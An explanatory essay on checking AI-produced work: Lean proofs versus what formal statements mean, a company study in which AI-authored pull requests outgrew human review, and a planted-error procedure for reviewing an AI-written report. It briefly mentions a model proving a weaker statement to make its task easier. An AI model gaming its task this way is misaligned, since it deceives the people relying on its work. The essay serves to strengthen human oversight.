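When the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. Lean would reject an argument that depended on a wrong sign, no matter how many human readers had missed the error. This is a much stronger guarantee than any number of reviewers can give, and it doesn't depend on whether the checker and the author have similar training.

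Checking a proof in Lean doesn't settle whether the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every number that is both even and odd is prime, because there are no such numbers. A reader who saw only "the computer has verified this theorem about primes" could be badly misled. Someone has to compare the formal definitions and conditions with the English version. For a long proof, that should be far less work than checking the argument, although a subtle definition can still require an expert to judge.

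Techno-Science notes that a formal proof also can't establish that a result is new or important. Mint reports that mathematicians have questioned whether the manuscripts are clear enough for others to follow and build on. A paper with a true theorem can still contain a wrong citation or an unreadable explanation.

An independent mathematician could write the formal statement before the model attempts a proof, as Zietsman recommends for code. The model then couldn't make its task easier by proving a weaker statement. This would suit well-known open problems better than results the model generates itself, which nobody can write down in advance.

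### When there is too much to read

A company that produces several times as much work with AI may not have enough people to review it all. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and examined 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold.

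| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read carefully, find no problems and approve without comment, but reviewers with twice the load probably read some pull requests less carefully.

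The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and neither did a rough measure of follow-up repairs. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that both measures miss many defects, and a defect that no reviewer notices may take months to cause trouble. The results come from one company that was unusually keen on AI, so other companies may have managed the change differently.

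Nearly a third of the changes had no human review by the end. MASAI kept at least one radiologist on every mammogram, so its results can't justify skipping human review. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. The editor could also add a random sample of the unread work to what people review, because if an AI reviewer chose everything they looked at, they would rarely see the errors it had missed.

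### A procedure for an AI-written report

Suppose an AI writes a report on a town's flood defences, with 400 checkable statements. The editor has Anna, Ben and an AI reviewer from a different company, plus Carla, an engineer who will arbitrate. In the table, "direct" means researchers have tested the step on AI-generated work or with AI advice. "Analogy" means the evidence comes from people checking other people's work.

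| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the AI starts, the editor lists the questions to answer, the permitted sources and 30 key figures to include | Direct for code, from small contrived tests; analogy for a report |
| 2 | Ben gets the questions and sources and works out the 30 figures before he sees the draft | Direct for medical decisions, with mixed results; analogy for a report |
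| 3 | The editor keeps a clean master copy and plants 20 errors in the reviewers' copy | Direct for measuring AI reviewers; analogy for people reading AI reports |
| 4 | Anna, Ben and the AI reviewer each get that copy, the requirements and the sources, but nobody else's findings | Analogy, mainly from mammograms and nursing |
| 5 | Each reviewer records the source line behind every figure they pass | Direct, but only with AI reviewers |
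| 6 | After all three lists are in, a program compares them, along with Ben's 30 figures | Analogy, from pilots and pharmacists who overlooked a visible difference |
| 7 | Carla checks every objection against the sources and the editor corrects the master copy | Analogy, from breast screening |
| 8 | The editor counts the planted errors that nobody reported | Direct as a measurement, but planted errors may be easier to find than real ones |

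Ben's calculation in step 2 is the only step in which a person judges before the AI's answer can influence him. Doing this for all 400 statements would mean writing the report again, so the editor should choose figures that would change the town's decisions. The program in step 6 must use Ben's original figures, even if he has since changed his mind.

Carla sees each disputed statement, the reasons for the objection and the relevant source, but she doesn't know which errors the editor planted. She looks at every objection, including those that only one reviewer raised. The editor could hide who raised each one so that she doesn't simply defer to Anna's experience. But Sossavi's results suggest that she might examine an AI's objection more sceptically if she knew it came from an AI, so hiding the names isn't obviously better. Whether the names are hidden should matter less if she opens the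 source every time.

Suppose Anna finds 14 of the 20 planted errors, Ben finds 12 and the AI reviewer finds 10. Together they find 17, and all three reviewers miss the other three, a combined miss rate of 15%. If they had the same individual miss rates but missed errors independently, all three would have missed only about one of the same errors. They also find 34 real errors, which Carla confirms. If real errors were as easy to find as planted ones, those 34 would be 85% of the total, so the report would have had about 40 real errors and about six would remain.

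Twenty planted errors are too few for the editor to rely on the estimate of six remaining errors. Allowing for chance, the reviewers' true combined miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, which would leave between one and 21 errors. If the editor planted 20 errors in each of five similar reports and the reviewers missed 15 of the 100, the range for this report would narrow to between three and 10. Planting all 100 in one report would give the same precision, but the reviewers would soon realise something was odd.

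The choice of planted errors also matters. *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, used real errors instead. They mixed 89 normal mammograms with 31 that radiologists had passed as normal before the women developed cancer. Nineteen radiologists recognised the cancer in 32% of their readings without a computer's help and in 42% with it.

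The editor could similarly save mistakes that got into print in earlier AI reports and plant new versions of them. Because earlier reviewers missed the originals, the new versions would probably be harder to catch than average and make the miss rate look too high. Invented errors are likely to make it look too low. Using both kinds and reporting their miss rates separately would give the editor a more realistic range.

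Finally, the editor can have someone check a random sample of the statements that nobody marked, preferably against a source that the reviewers didn't use. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for how many such checks it takes to show that review is no longer needed. The editor divides three by the highest acceptable error rate to get the approximate number of checks, and none of them can find an error. To claim that fewer than 1% of unmarked statements are wrong, the editor would need about 300 checks without an error. That is most of the statements in one report, but the editor could spread the checks over ten reports and take 30 statements from each.
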